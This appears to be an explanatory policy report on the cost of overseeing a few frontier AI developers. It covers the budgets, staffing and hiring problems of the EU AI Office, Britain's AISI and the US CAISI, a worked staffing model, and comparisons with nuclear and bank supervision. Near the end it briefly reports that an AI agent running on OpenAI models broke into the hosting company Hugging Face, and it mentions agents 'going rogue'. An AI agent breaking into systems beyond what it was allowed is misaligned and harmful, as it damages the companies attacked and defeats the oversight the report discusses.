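# What it costs to regulate a handful of frontier AI developers

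## Why is overseeing a few AI developers thought to be cheap?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have written rules specifically for these companies because they think the most capable models are the most likely to help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or to behave in ways their makers did not intend. Most of the rules call for developers to test their models for such dangers, document how they manage them, and report serious incidents.

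People often argue that overseeing a few frontier AI developers costs little, for three reasons. First, training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few firms can afford it, so a small public body can oversee them all. Second, those firms are rich, so complying with the rules costs them little compared with what they already spend. Third, the rules apply only to those firms, so everyone else can carry on as before.

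Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes all three claims while proposing four institutions to govern frontier AI. He writes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, that "compliance costs would be a small fraction of the overall cost of development", and that smaller training runs would not be subject to the regulation.

### Few firms, and rich ones

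There are few frontier AI developers because training a frontier model takes so much compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out during training. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A developer would have to run about a thousand of these chips at that speed for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law.

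According to Belfield, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times what it had used for GPT-2. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. It would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a data centre drawing about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. No start-up or academic group could raise that much money, which in his view leaves five to ten companies in the world for governments to worry about. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States alone. Whether the group will stay that small is disputed.

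Training on this scale is also hard to hide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that it takes scarce chips and energy, so officials can find out who is scaling up by tracking them, and can use these inputs to predict roughly how capable the next model will be. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59.

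Belfield expected each company to manage only one or two frontier runs a year, so a regulator overseeing five to ten companies would have five to twenty runs a year to follow. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), which designs an official approval scheme for frontier models, a public body that oversees few developers makes fewer inspections. It also has fewer applications open at once, so it needs fewer specialists and can decide each application sooner, which shortens the wait for developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar view of a scheme in which developers submit safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If the scheme covers few developers, the regulator spends less on enforcement and reviews each case more promptly and thoroughly.

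Training a frontier model costs so much that few developers can do it, which also makes the cost of compliance look minor. *Certified Safe* cites projections that a single frontier model could cost $1 billion to train by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. A hypothetical rule that cost a developer $10 million per model would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but would double the cost of a $10 million one.

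### Leaving everyone else alone

The rules therefore have a threshold below which they do not apply. Basing it on training compute is practical because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and because compute tracks cost, the duties fall on the companies with the most money, as Heim and Koessler note. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, an account of workshops with academics, companies and civil society, Toner and Fist observe that a threshold set at the most expensive models "would automatically exempt smaller developers".

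Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate by company instead of by model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They argue, in part, that officials will be short of time, attention and technical competence for some years, even with unlimited money, and that a high threshold keeps officials from having to oversee too many companies. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has since proposed something similar. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises its June 2026 policy framework, which would cover a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

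Some people who favour a narrow scope do not call it cheap. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want governments to scrutinise the few most powerful systems most closely and spare small, predictable models needless bureaucracy. They also think that national oversight bodies will need "far greater funding and talent" than almost any existing plan provides.

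### The laws and the public bodies

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, has a category for the most capable models called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs there. The company behind such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

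California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The final version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. GPT-4's training compute was above the European threshold but well below this one. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of scholars for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written in response, took no position on any particular bill and described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools".

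Three states have since passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds that the laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois adds a yearly third-party audit of developers' compliance from 2028. No comparable federal statute exists. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from late 2026, the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while several bills with mandatory audits or pre-release testing are pending in Congress.

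The public bodies differ in what they can make a company do. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the regulator that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. A developer that wants to sell in the EU must by law meet the duties the office oversees.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models with the developers' agreement. Neither can punish a company that refuses, and AISI has no regulatory powers of its own. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the British government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it while keeping its basic aims. CAISI, a testing and standards body in the Department of Commerce, was similarly renamed under the Trump administration. Before the 2024 election, the Labour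 Party promised to go further, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the government had not acted on the promise when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

### Four kinds of cost

People who disagree about whether this oversight is cheap are often counting different costs. Four kinds come up, and different people bear them.

Administrative cost is what the public body spends, most obviously on salaries, to write the rules, supervise the companies and enforce the law. (EU documents also use the term for companies' paperwork costs, which are separate.) The design of the law affects when the work arrives. *Safety cases for frontier AI* compares two approaches. If officials write specific rules, they can check fairly easily whether a company has followed them, but drafting the rules and keeping them current may take a lot of work. If they ask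 for a safety case instead, they may have less to draft at the start, but they must then have experts review each submission.

Compliance cost is what the regulated company spends to meet the rules, through testing, record-keeping, security work and outside auditors' fees. Some of it depends on how well governments coordinate. Bommasani and colleagues regard harmonisation between states as critical to reducing the burden on developers, who otherwise have to satisfy several sets of requirements for the same model.

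Delaying a model causes losses that nobody is billed for. In the later stages of the regime Belfield sketches, a regulator could hold back a model until the developer had run more tests or added more protections. Meanwhile, the developer loses sales and its customers go without the model. The customers may lose more than the developer does, because Ritchie and colleagues expect competition to pass most of AI's economic value on to the people and businesses that use it. A company may also decide not to release a model at all. Ritchie and colleagues raise this possibility for Britain, a fairly small market, where a developer might leave rather than comply with requirements it does not already meet. Anthropic's draft federal bill, based on its framework, would keep government blocks rare. The Department of Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable,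 near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Regulators can also make mistakes because developers know things about their models that officials do not, a condition economists call information asymmetry. Officials may demand a measure that costs money and makes nobody safer, a danger that *Safety cases for frontier AI* associates with badly specified rules. They may also allow a dangerous model, and the public bears any harm that results. Better tests would reduce that risk but not remove it. Bengio and colleagues point out that current evaluations can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A threshold can cause the same kind of error. Ball and Ramakrishnan reckon that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outdid many frontier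 models at coding and mathematics in 2024.

### What the company would have spent anyway

Compliance cost can also mislead because companies do some of the required work without any law. The incremental cost is the part of the compliance cost that a company would not have spent without the rule. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $2 million checking whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. A new law makes the check compulsory and also requires a report to the regulator, which takes $100,000 of staff time to write. The compliance cost is $2.1 million, but the incremental cost is $100,000 because the developer would have run the check anyway.

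The argument that oversight is cheap relies on this distinction. Belfield argues that a frontier training run is long and costly, and that the company already assesses the risks when it plans one, so meeting best practice and showing the assessment to a government "would not represent a significant additional burden". *Safety cases for frontier AI* makes a similar distinction. Better risk management costs extra only for developers that currently fall short of the required standard. Documentation, which means keeping records and arranging them into an explicit argument, is an additional cost, though templates and shared industry standards can reduce it.

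Calculating an incremental cost requires guessing what the company would have done without the law, and that guess can go out of date. If a rival's launch would have pushed the developer in the example to skip its $2 million test, the rule's incremental cost is the full $2.1 million, and the test takes place only because of the rule.

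## What do governments spend on oversight now, and whom can they hire?

Governments spend little on overseeing frontier developers, relative to national budgets. AISI, the best funded of the three main public bodies, had £66 million in 2025-26, and CAISI had $10 million in the US fiscal year 2026. Hiring has been harder than funding, because developers pay people who understand frontier models many times what governments pay, and because some governments' own rules exclude or delay good candidates.

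### The AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which drew on reporting by Politico.

A member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had enough technical staff to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). She said most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

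Journalists counted slightly fewer staff a few weeks later. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 on 28 July, and tportal reported 37. None of the sources explains the difference. Some staff may have left, or the Commission may have counted temporary staff whom the journalists left out. Either way, the unit that supervises the most capable models has about 40 people.

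Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a higher figure, 71, for the safety unit and the unit for AI regulation and compliance combined. If the safety unit has 36 to 40 people, the compliance unit has 31 to 35. Many of the office's other 70 or so staff probably have little to do with frontier developers, because the office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025). Even the 71 do not spend all their time on frontier developers, because the Act also places duties on companies with less capable general-purpose models.

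At the end of July, Politis reported that the Commission expected to add about 40 more contract posts across the two units during 2027. On 31 July, AP reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. These are probably the same posts, since the numbers nearly match and the reports appeared at about the same time, although AP's wording suggests that the new staff were about to start. If they are the same, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 110 once the Commission fills the posts.

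The office's annual spending is less clear than its headcount. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, puts the office's initial funding at €46.5 million. AISI started with £100 million, more than twice as much.

### AISI

DSIT (2025), the British science department that houses AISI, set out its plans for the institute's budget in October 2025. AISI would get £66 million in 2025-26 and then £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30, or £240 million over those four years. The drop to £60 million is a 9 percent cut even before inflation, though DSIT described the funding as enough to maintain current operations. It also called its figures a guide and kept the freedom to move money between years.

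Britain's AI Security Institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff on its website. Its budget leaves out some of what Britain spends on this work, because it also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, about 23 times its annual budget. Other researchers use these programmes too, so only part of that sum is a cost of testing frontier models.

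In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, although it specifies three years for a smaller grant to another institute in the same package. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, give no period either. If AISI receives the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it receives everything in one year, its budget will triple to £180 million and then fall back.

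The same budget put more than twice as much into other kinds of AI security. techUK counts at least £415 million in total for AI security, including £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Most of that money pays for defences against attacks, regardless of whose model the attacker uses, so it is not an administrative cost of overseeing developers. A possible exception is the National Agentic Security Unit, which will receive £40 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It will investigate incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) go rogue.

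### CAISI

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ shows that Congress worded the grant as "up to" $10 million. The money came out of the $1.85 billion for CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was about half a percent of that total.

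Two other sources give different figures. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (Transformer, July 2026) puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) uses $11.0 million as the baseline for the administration's fiscal 2027 request.

The administration asked Congress to raise that $11.0 million to $28.0 million and to cut NIST's total funding from $1,847 million to $854 million. It wanted CAISI to lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and to analyse China's most advanced models.

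Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2027 by mid-November. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's level, which is about $10 million a year for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists a proposed $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for CAISI.

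A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, told a House hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year".

Obernolte had already offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million when the House science committee considered the bill in June. He withdrew it, saying that it was not yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reports. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Transformer reports that House appropriators had set a ceiling of $20 million, which the rules did not let the committee exceed. The $20 million therefore reflects a budget rule more than any estimate of the work, and the $100 million is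 Obernolte's own provisional judgement.

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites The Information, a technology news site, for this. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Department of Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described the centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

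CAISI's staff size is uncertain. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI still employed about 250 people then, CAISI had fewer than 85.

| Body | Money | Staff | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | €46.5 million in initial funding (launched 2024) | More than 140 (June 2026), with 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit (June to July 2026) and 71 in the safety and compliance units together (July 2026) | About 40 more posts in the two units during 2027 |
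| AISI (UK) | £66 million (2025-26) | About 250 (August 2025) | £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 with no stated period |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million (fiscal 2026), or about $15 million with its loan | Probably fewer than 85 (July 2026) | $28 million (administration's request for fiscal 2027); $20 million a year (H.R. 9363); about $100 million a year (Obernolte) |

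### Beside what the industry spends

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. CAISI's $10 million is about 0.0014 percent of that:

$10 million ÷ $725,000 million ≈ 0.000014

At that rate, the four companies spend $10 million about every seven minutes. AISI's £66 million, about $89 million at the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025, equals a little over an hour of the companies' spending. Obernolte's $100 million would be about 0.014 percent of their annual spending.

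These percentages understate public spending relative to the cost of developing frontier models. Much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that also serve ordinary business customers, and the four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. A closer comparison is the $1 billion training run that *Certified Safe* cites for 2027. CAISI's budget is 1 percent of that cost, and Obernolte's figure is 10 percent.

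By either comparison, governments could easily afford much larger oversight bodies, as the cheapness argument claims. That doesn't show whether present budgets are adequate, and the little evidence available suggests that a larger budget helps. Transformer looked at the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models. The reports list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, which has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but had little more than a sixth of AISI's funding. Funding may not fully explain the difference, because CAISI may have found flaws that nobody published. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

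### Pay

The industry's wealth also makes the government's job harder, because public bodies must recruit from the same small group of people as the developers. In 2025 the EU's AI Office advertised posts at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, on which staff pay very little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, and a few receive hundreds of millions, according to Transformer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but do not compete with what AI experts can earn.

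If all 140 people at the AI Office earned $120,000, the top of the advertised range, their salaries would total $16.8 million a year. The same money would pay for 16 engineers at $1 million each. CAISI's entire $10 million would pay for ten, with nothing left for computers or other staff.

András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little flexibility to attract people from private companies. A larger budget would let its AI Office create more posts, but the office still could not pay an exceptional candidate more than the scales allow.

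Some specialists will evidently give up a great deal of income to work in government oversight. Simon Möller left Google for the AI Office's safety unit, and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the RAND research institute, was its first member of staff. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, is CAISI's head of AI safety. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. A public body can therefore assemble a small expert team, but it is less clear that enough such people exist to staff the larger bodies that Obernolte and others want.

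### Rules, delays and vacancies in Brussels

Higher salaries would not solve the AI Office's other hiring problems. The Commission employs only EU citizens, which excludes most of the engineers who have worked at American and British laboratories. It also faces pressure to balance its staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth believes this is an unwritten political preference, not a formal requirement, but Transformer reports that it has slowed hiring and further reduced the choice of candidates.

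Few people are eligible. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, said the office would struggle to find enough European AI specialists even if it had the capacity to hire more. Many move to the United States for better pay or settle in cities with a large AI industry, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam, and few choose Brussels.

Those who do apply wait several months for a decision. Some take another job in the meantime, according to Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Companies in a fast-growing industry are unlikely to make good candidates wait that long, so the office probably loses some of the people it most wants.

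Senior posts were also slow to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, managed it in the interim, according to tportal. The unit helped prepare the Code of Practice during the vacancy. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, had been appointed by the end of July 2026.

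In January 2026 the Commission put Matthieu Delescluse in charge of the safety unit. He is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience who previously worked on telecommunications policy, mobile roaming charges and the distribution of EU technology funds. He has no direct experience in AI safety. That may matter less than it seems, since the head of an enforcement unit needs to know how to use the Commission's legal powers, and Möller leads the technical work. But it makes the unit depend heavily on the specialists below him.

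The office has had trouble keeping specialists as well. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy at the organisation Pour Demain, argues that more money will not be enough and that the Commission must also offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. The posts planned for 2027 are contract positions, so they may not offer that security.

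### Short stays in Washington

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that government struggles to recruit experts in testing models because they could easily earn more at private companies. He therefore wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government work, FedScoop reports.

Short appointments make low pay easier to accept, because a specialist gives up a laboratory salary only briefly. They also bring in people who know how the latest models work. But the agency has to recruit constantly, and each time someone leaves, it loses knowledge of earlier tests and of how particular companies behave. Someone who expects to return to a developer may also hesitate to anger one, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

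Politics can make such a move riskier. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Anyone considering leaving a lab for CAISI now has reason to fear that a previous employer could count against them. A larger budget would not remove that risk. H.R. 9363 might help a little, because putting CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish it.

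### Why AISI hired faster

AISI has avoided many of these obstacles. It can employ people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, so it can consider candidates whom the AI Office must reject. It can also pay more than normal civil service rates. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the institute was designed to work like "great startups within government", free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Its larger initial budget helped it recruit more people, and London already had many of the people it needed.

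The work may also attract researchers. AISI's staff test leading models before release, have access to very large public computers, and work under people who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers who join can keep doing research that would interest an AI laboratory.

Uuk also notes that many people at AISI may be able to concentrate entirely on advanced models, without working inside a regulatory system. Staff at the AI Office, by contrast, have to apply a law, which involves formal requests, legal deadlines and decisions that a company may challenge in court. Some researchers will find this work less appealing.

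AISI has had all of these advantages at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Commission could in principle copy some of them by recruiting faster, raising pay or relaxing the citizenship rule for technical posts, but it could not give up enforcing the law, which is why the AI Office needs these specialists. If AISI recruits well mainly because it is a research body, a regulator with the same budget would probably attract fewer of them.

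### Borrowed expertise

A public body can also use people it does not employ. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting in summer 2026, according to Politis. The panel has more members than the safety unit has staff. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, one of its most capable models. The Commission has also invited bids from outside organisations to provide technical assistance on AI safety.

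AISI also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants, and works with research teams elsewhere. CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and testing, so the United States can benefit from some of the work Britain pays for.

Contracts and panels avoid some of the hiring problems. A contractor can pay market salaries, and an expert can advise the Commission without giving up a university post. But officials still have to decide what to ask for, judge the answers and act on them. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that designing good rules, such as a compute threshold or a requirement for audits, takes people who understand in detail how companies train and deploy models. The AI Office therefore needs some of these specialists on its own staff, even if it pays others to do the testing.

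## How many supervisors would be enough, and who should pay them?

The AI Office's safety and compliance units together had about 70 people in July 2026. Published staffing targets for their work range from 150 to more than 200, though these cover different duties and their backers have published few calculations to support them. By a rough calculation, supervising frontier developers alone would take about 100 people and cost about $5 million a year per developer. American nuclear operators pay a similar yearly fee for each reactor.

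### The published targets

The highest target comes from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) called for more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. The Commission had promised 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and he wanted the same for AI. He also pointed to Britain's institute, which had more than 150 staff although it had no law to enforce, while only about 30 people at the AI Office were working on the Act.

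Voss expected most of the staff to work on the most advanced models, because the office needs people who understand each systemic risk, the market and the law, and who can keep up with the technology. But the two units also do work unrelated to frontier developers, such as guidance on banned uses of AI. His target of 200 staff therefore covers enforcement of much of the Act. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the Commission was aiming for only about 160 people in the whole office.

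Pour Demain, where Jimmy Farrell works, also arrived at 160 supervisors, but for general-purpose models alone. It found the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least that many by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

Christoph describes how those supervisors would use the office's new powers. If a developer's documents do not settle a matter, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to source code if necessary. Before evaluating a model or ordering changes to it, they may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers in that dialogue legally binding. Each step requires people who can tell whether a technical answer is complete, and the later steps also require lawyers.

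A figure of more than 150 has weaker support. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article published by Dagens PS in August 2026, gives it without any reasoning, straight after an estimate that about 35 people now supervise the most powerful models. The article credits the estimate of 35 to an AI researcher called Théophile Touzet. This is probably Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, who gave the same estimate to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It is unclear whether the 150 is also hers. Her advice to Soares was to concentrate the existing staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

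The Commission has estimated the staff needed for a related job. In November 2025 it proposed that the AI Office should supervise some AI systems, such as chatbots, as well as the models underneath them. The office would take on systems whose maker also built the model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) estimates that this would take 53 full-time equivalents, 15 of whom the Commission could move from other work. National authorities would need 117 between them to do the same job, more than twice as many, presumably because each country would have to build up its own expertise.

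That leaves 38 new posts. According to Soares, the Commission has proposed adding the same number of employees to the AI Office. If these are the same posts, the Commission is hiring mainly for the new work on AI systems, and the team that supervises frontier models may hardly grow. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

### A staffing example

The number of supervisors needed depends on how many developers there are, how often they release models and how closely officials examine each release. All inputs to the illustrative example below are assumptions.

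Suppose a regulator oversees seven developers, each of which makes four major releases a year. Officials spend six staff-months on each release, perhaps three people working for two months. They read the developer's safety report, repeat some of its tests and write up what they find. Between releases, a standing team of five follows each developer's incidents, security and training plans.

The regulator also employs eight specialists in each of four risk areas. The Next Web lists four systemic risks in the Commission's guidance: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations and large-scale manipulation. Finally, 25 lawyers draft requests, run investigations and defend decisions in court.

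| Task | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing releases | 7 developers × 4 releases × 6 months ÷ 12 | 14 |
| Standing teams | 7 developers × 5 people | 35 |
| Risk specialists | 4 areas × 8 people | 32 |
| Lawyers | | 25 |
| Total | | 106 |

Each developer adds seven people to the total, two for its releases and five for its standing team. The 57 specialists and lawyers are there however many developers the regulator oversees:

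staff = 57 + (7 × number of developers)

With 14 developers, the regulator needs 155 people. Its staff per developer falls from about 15 to 11, because more companies share the same specialists. With three developers it still needs 78 people, or 26 for each, and with only one it would need 64, since it would still have to understand biology, cybersecurity and the law. Belfield and others argue that oversight is cheap because there are few companies to watch. In this example, having few companies keeps the total down, but each company costs more to supervise.

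The total also changes with the other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | 3 developers | 7 developers | 14 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 106 | 155 |
| 12 releases a year instead of 4 | 90 | 134 | 211 |
| Standing teams of 10 instead of 5 | 93 | 141 | 225 |
| 4 specialists per risk instead of 8 | 62 | 90 | 139 |
| 50 lawyers instead of 25 | 103 | 131 | 180 |

A regulator supervising seven developers would need 194 people if developers release models monthly, the standing teams have ten people each and the regulator employs 50 lawyers. It would need 49 with two releases a year, standing teams of two, four specialists per risk and 12 lawyers. These calculations can't show which estimate is more accurate, because no regulator has yet supervised frontier developers with full powers for long enough to show how much work a release takes.

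Pour Demain's target of 160 staff would be enough for 14 frontier developers on the original assumptions. The AI Office oversees more companies than that. Transformer counted 27 signatories to the Code of Practice by mid-September 2025, but most of them do not make frontier models and need less attention. So 160 looks reasonable for all general-purpose models and generous for seven frontier developers, unless releases become much more frequent.

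The example also leaves out managers, support staff and anyone to deal with complaints, which people and companies can now send to the AI Office through an online tool described in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It assumes a steady flow of work too. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Soares recounts. Investigating an incident like that could occupy many of a regulator's cyber specialists for months.

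### What the example would cost

AISI had £66 million and about 250 staff in 2025-26, or £264,000 (about $356,000) per person, which covers computing, grants and other costs as well as salaries. Using that figure as a rough guide, 106 people would cost about $38 million a year, or $5.4 million for each of seven developers. Supervising 14 developers would cost $55 million, or $3.9 million each.

If the regulator paid each of its 32 specialists another $500,000 a year to compete with the developers for staff, it would spend $16 million more a year. The cost per developer would rise to $7.7 million, which is still less than 1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

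A regulator could also contract out some of the specialist work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the AI Office's tender for outside technical help is worth €9.08 million. At AISI's average cost per person, that would pay for about 30 people for one year, close to the 32 specialists in the example. If the contracts last several years, the money would cover fewer people at a time.

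### Nuclear plants, banks and online platforms

Other regulators already supervise small numbers of rich, technically complicated companies. Their staffing gives some idea of whether 15 people per developer is plausible.

| What is supervised | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (example above) | 15 | $5.4 million |
| US nuclear reactor | About 31, if the regulator's whole staff is divided by the number of reactors | About $10 million on the same basis; yearly fee of about $5 million |
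| Very large bank | About 65 examiners from one agency at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | €5 million to €6 million (average European Central Bank fee) |
| Very large online platform or search engine | About 8, if the Commission has the 200 staff it promised | A little over €2 million (average fee for 2024) |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about 2,900 staff and a budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2024, when 94 commercial reactors were operating. Dividing the budget by the number of reactors overstates the cost of regulating each one, because the NRC also regulates nuclear fuel, waste and the radioactive materials that hospitals use. Its inspection system is a more useful comparison. At least two resident inspectors work full time at each plant, with access to the control room and company records, and they can call on specialists elsewhere in the agency. The NRC limits how long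 inspectors stay at one plant to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect.

The standing teams in the example would do a similar job, but AI supervisors would have less established knowledge to rely on. A reactor runs for decades on a design that engineers understand well, so an inspector can check its operation against detailed technical standards. Two inspectors may be enough for a reactor because the NRC did much of the work when it licensed the plant. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and researchers don't yet agree on which test results would show that a model is safe.

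Even a large permanent team of supervisors can miss a serious problem if it relies on what the company chooses to report. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve had its own team there. That year the bank lost about $6.2 billion on a set of complicated trades. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the trades out of some of its reports to the OCC, and that the examiners learned how large the positions were from the press.

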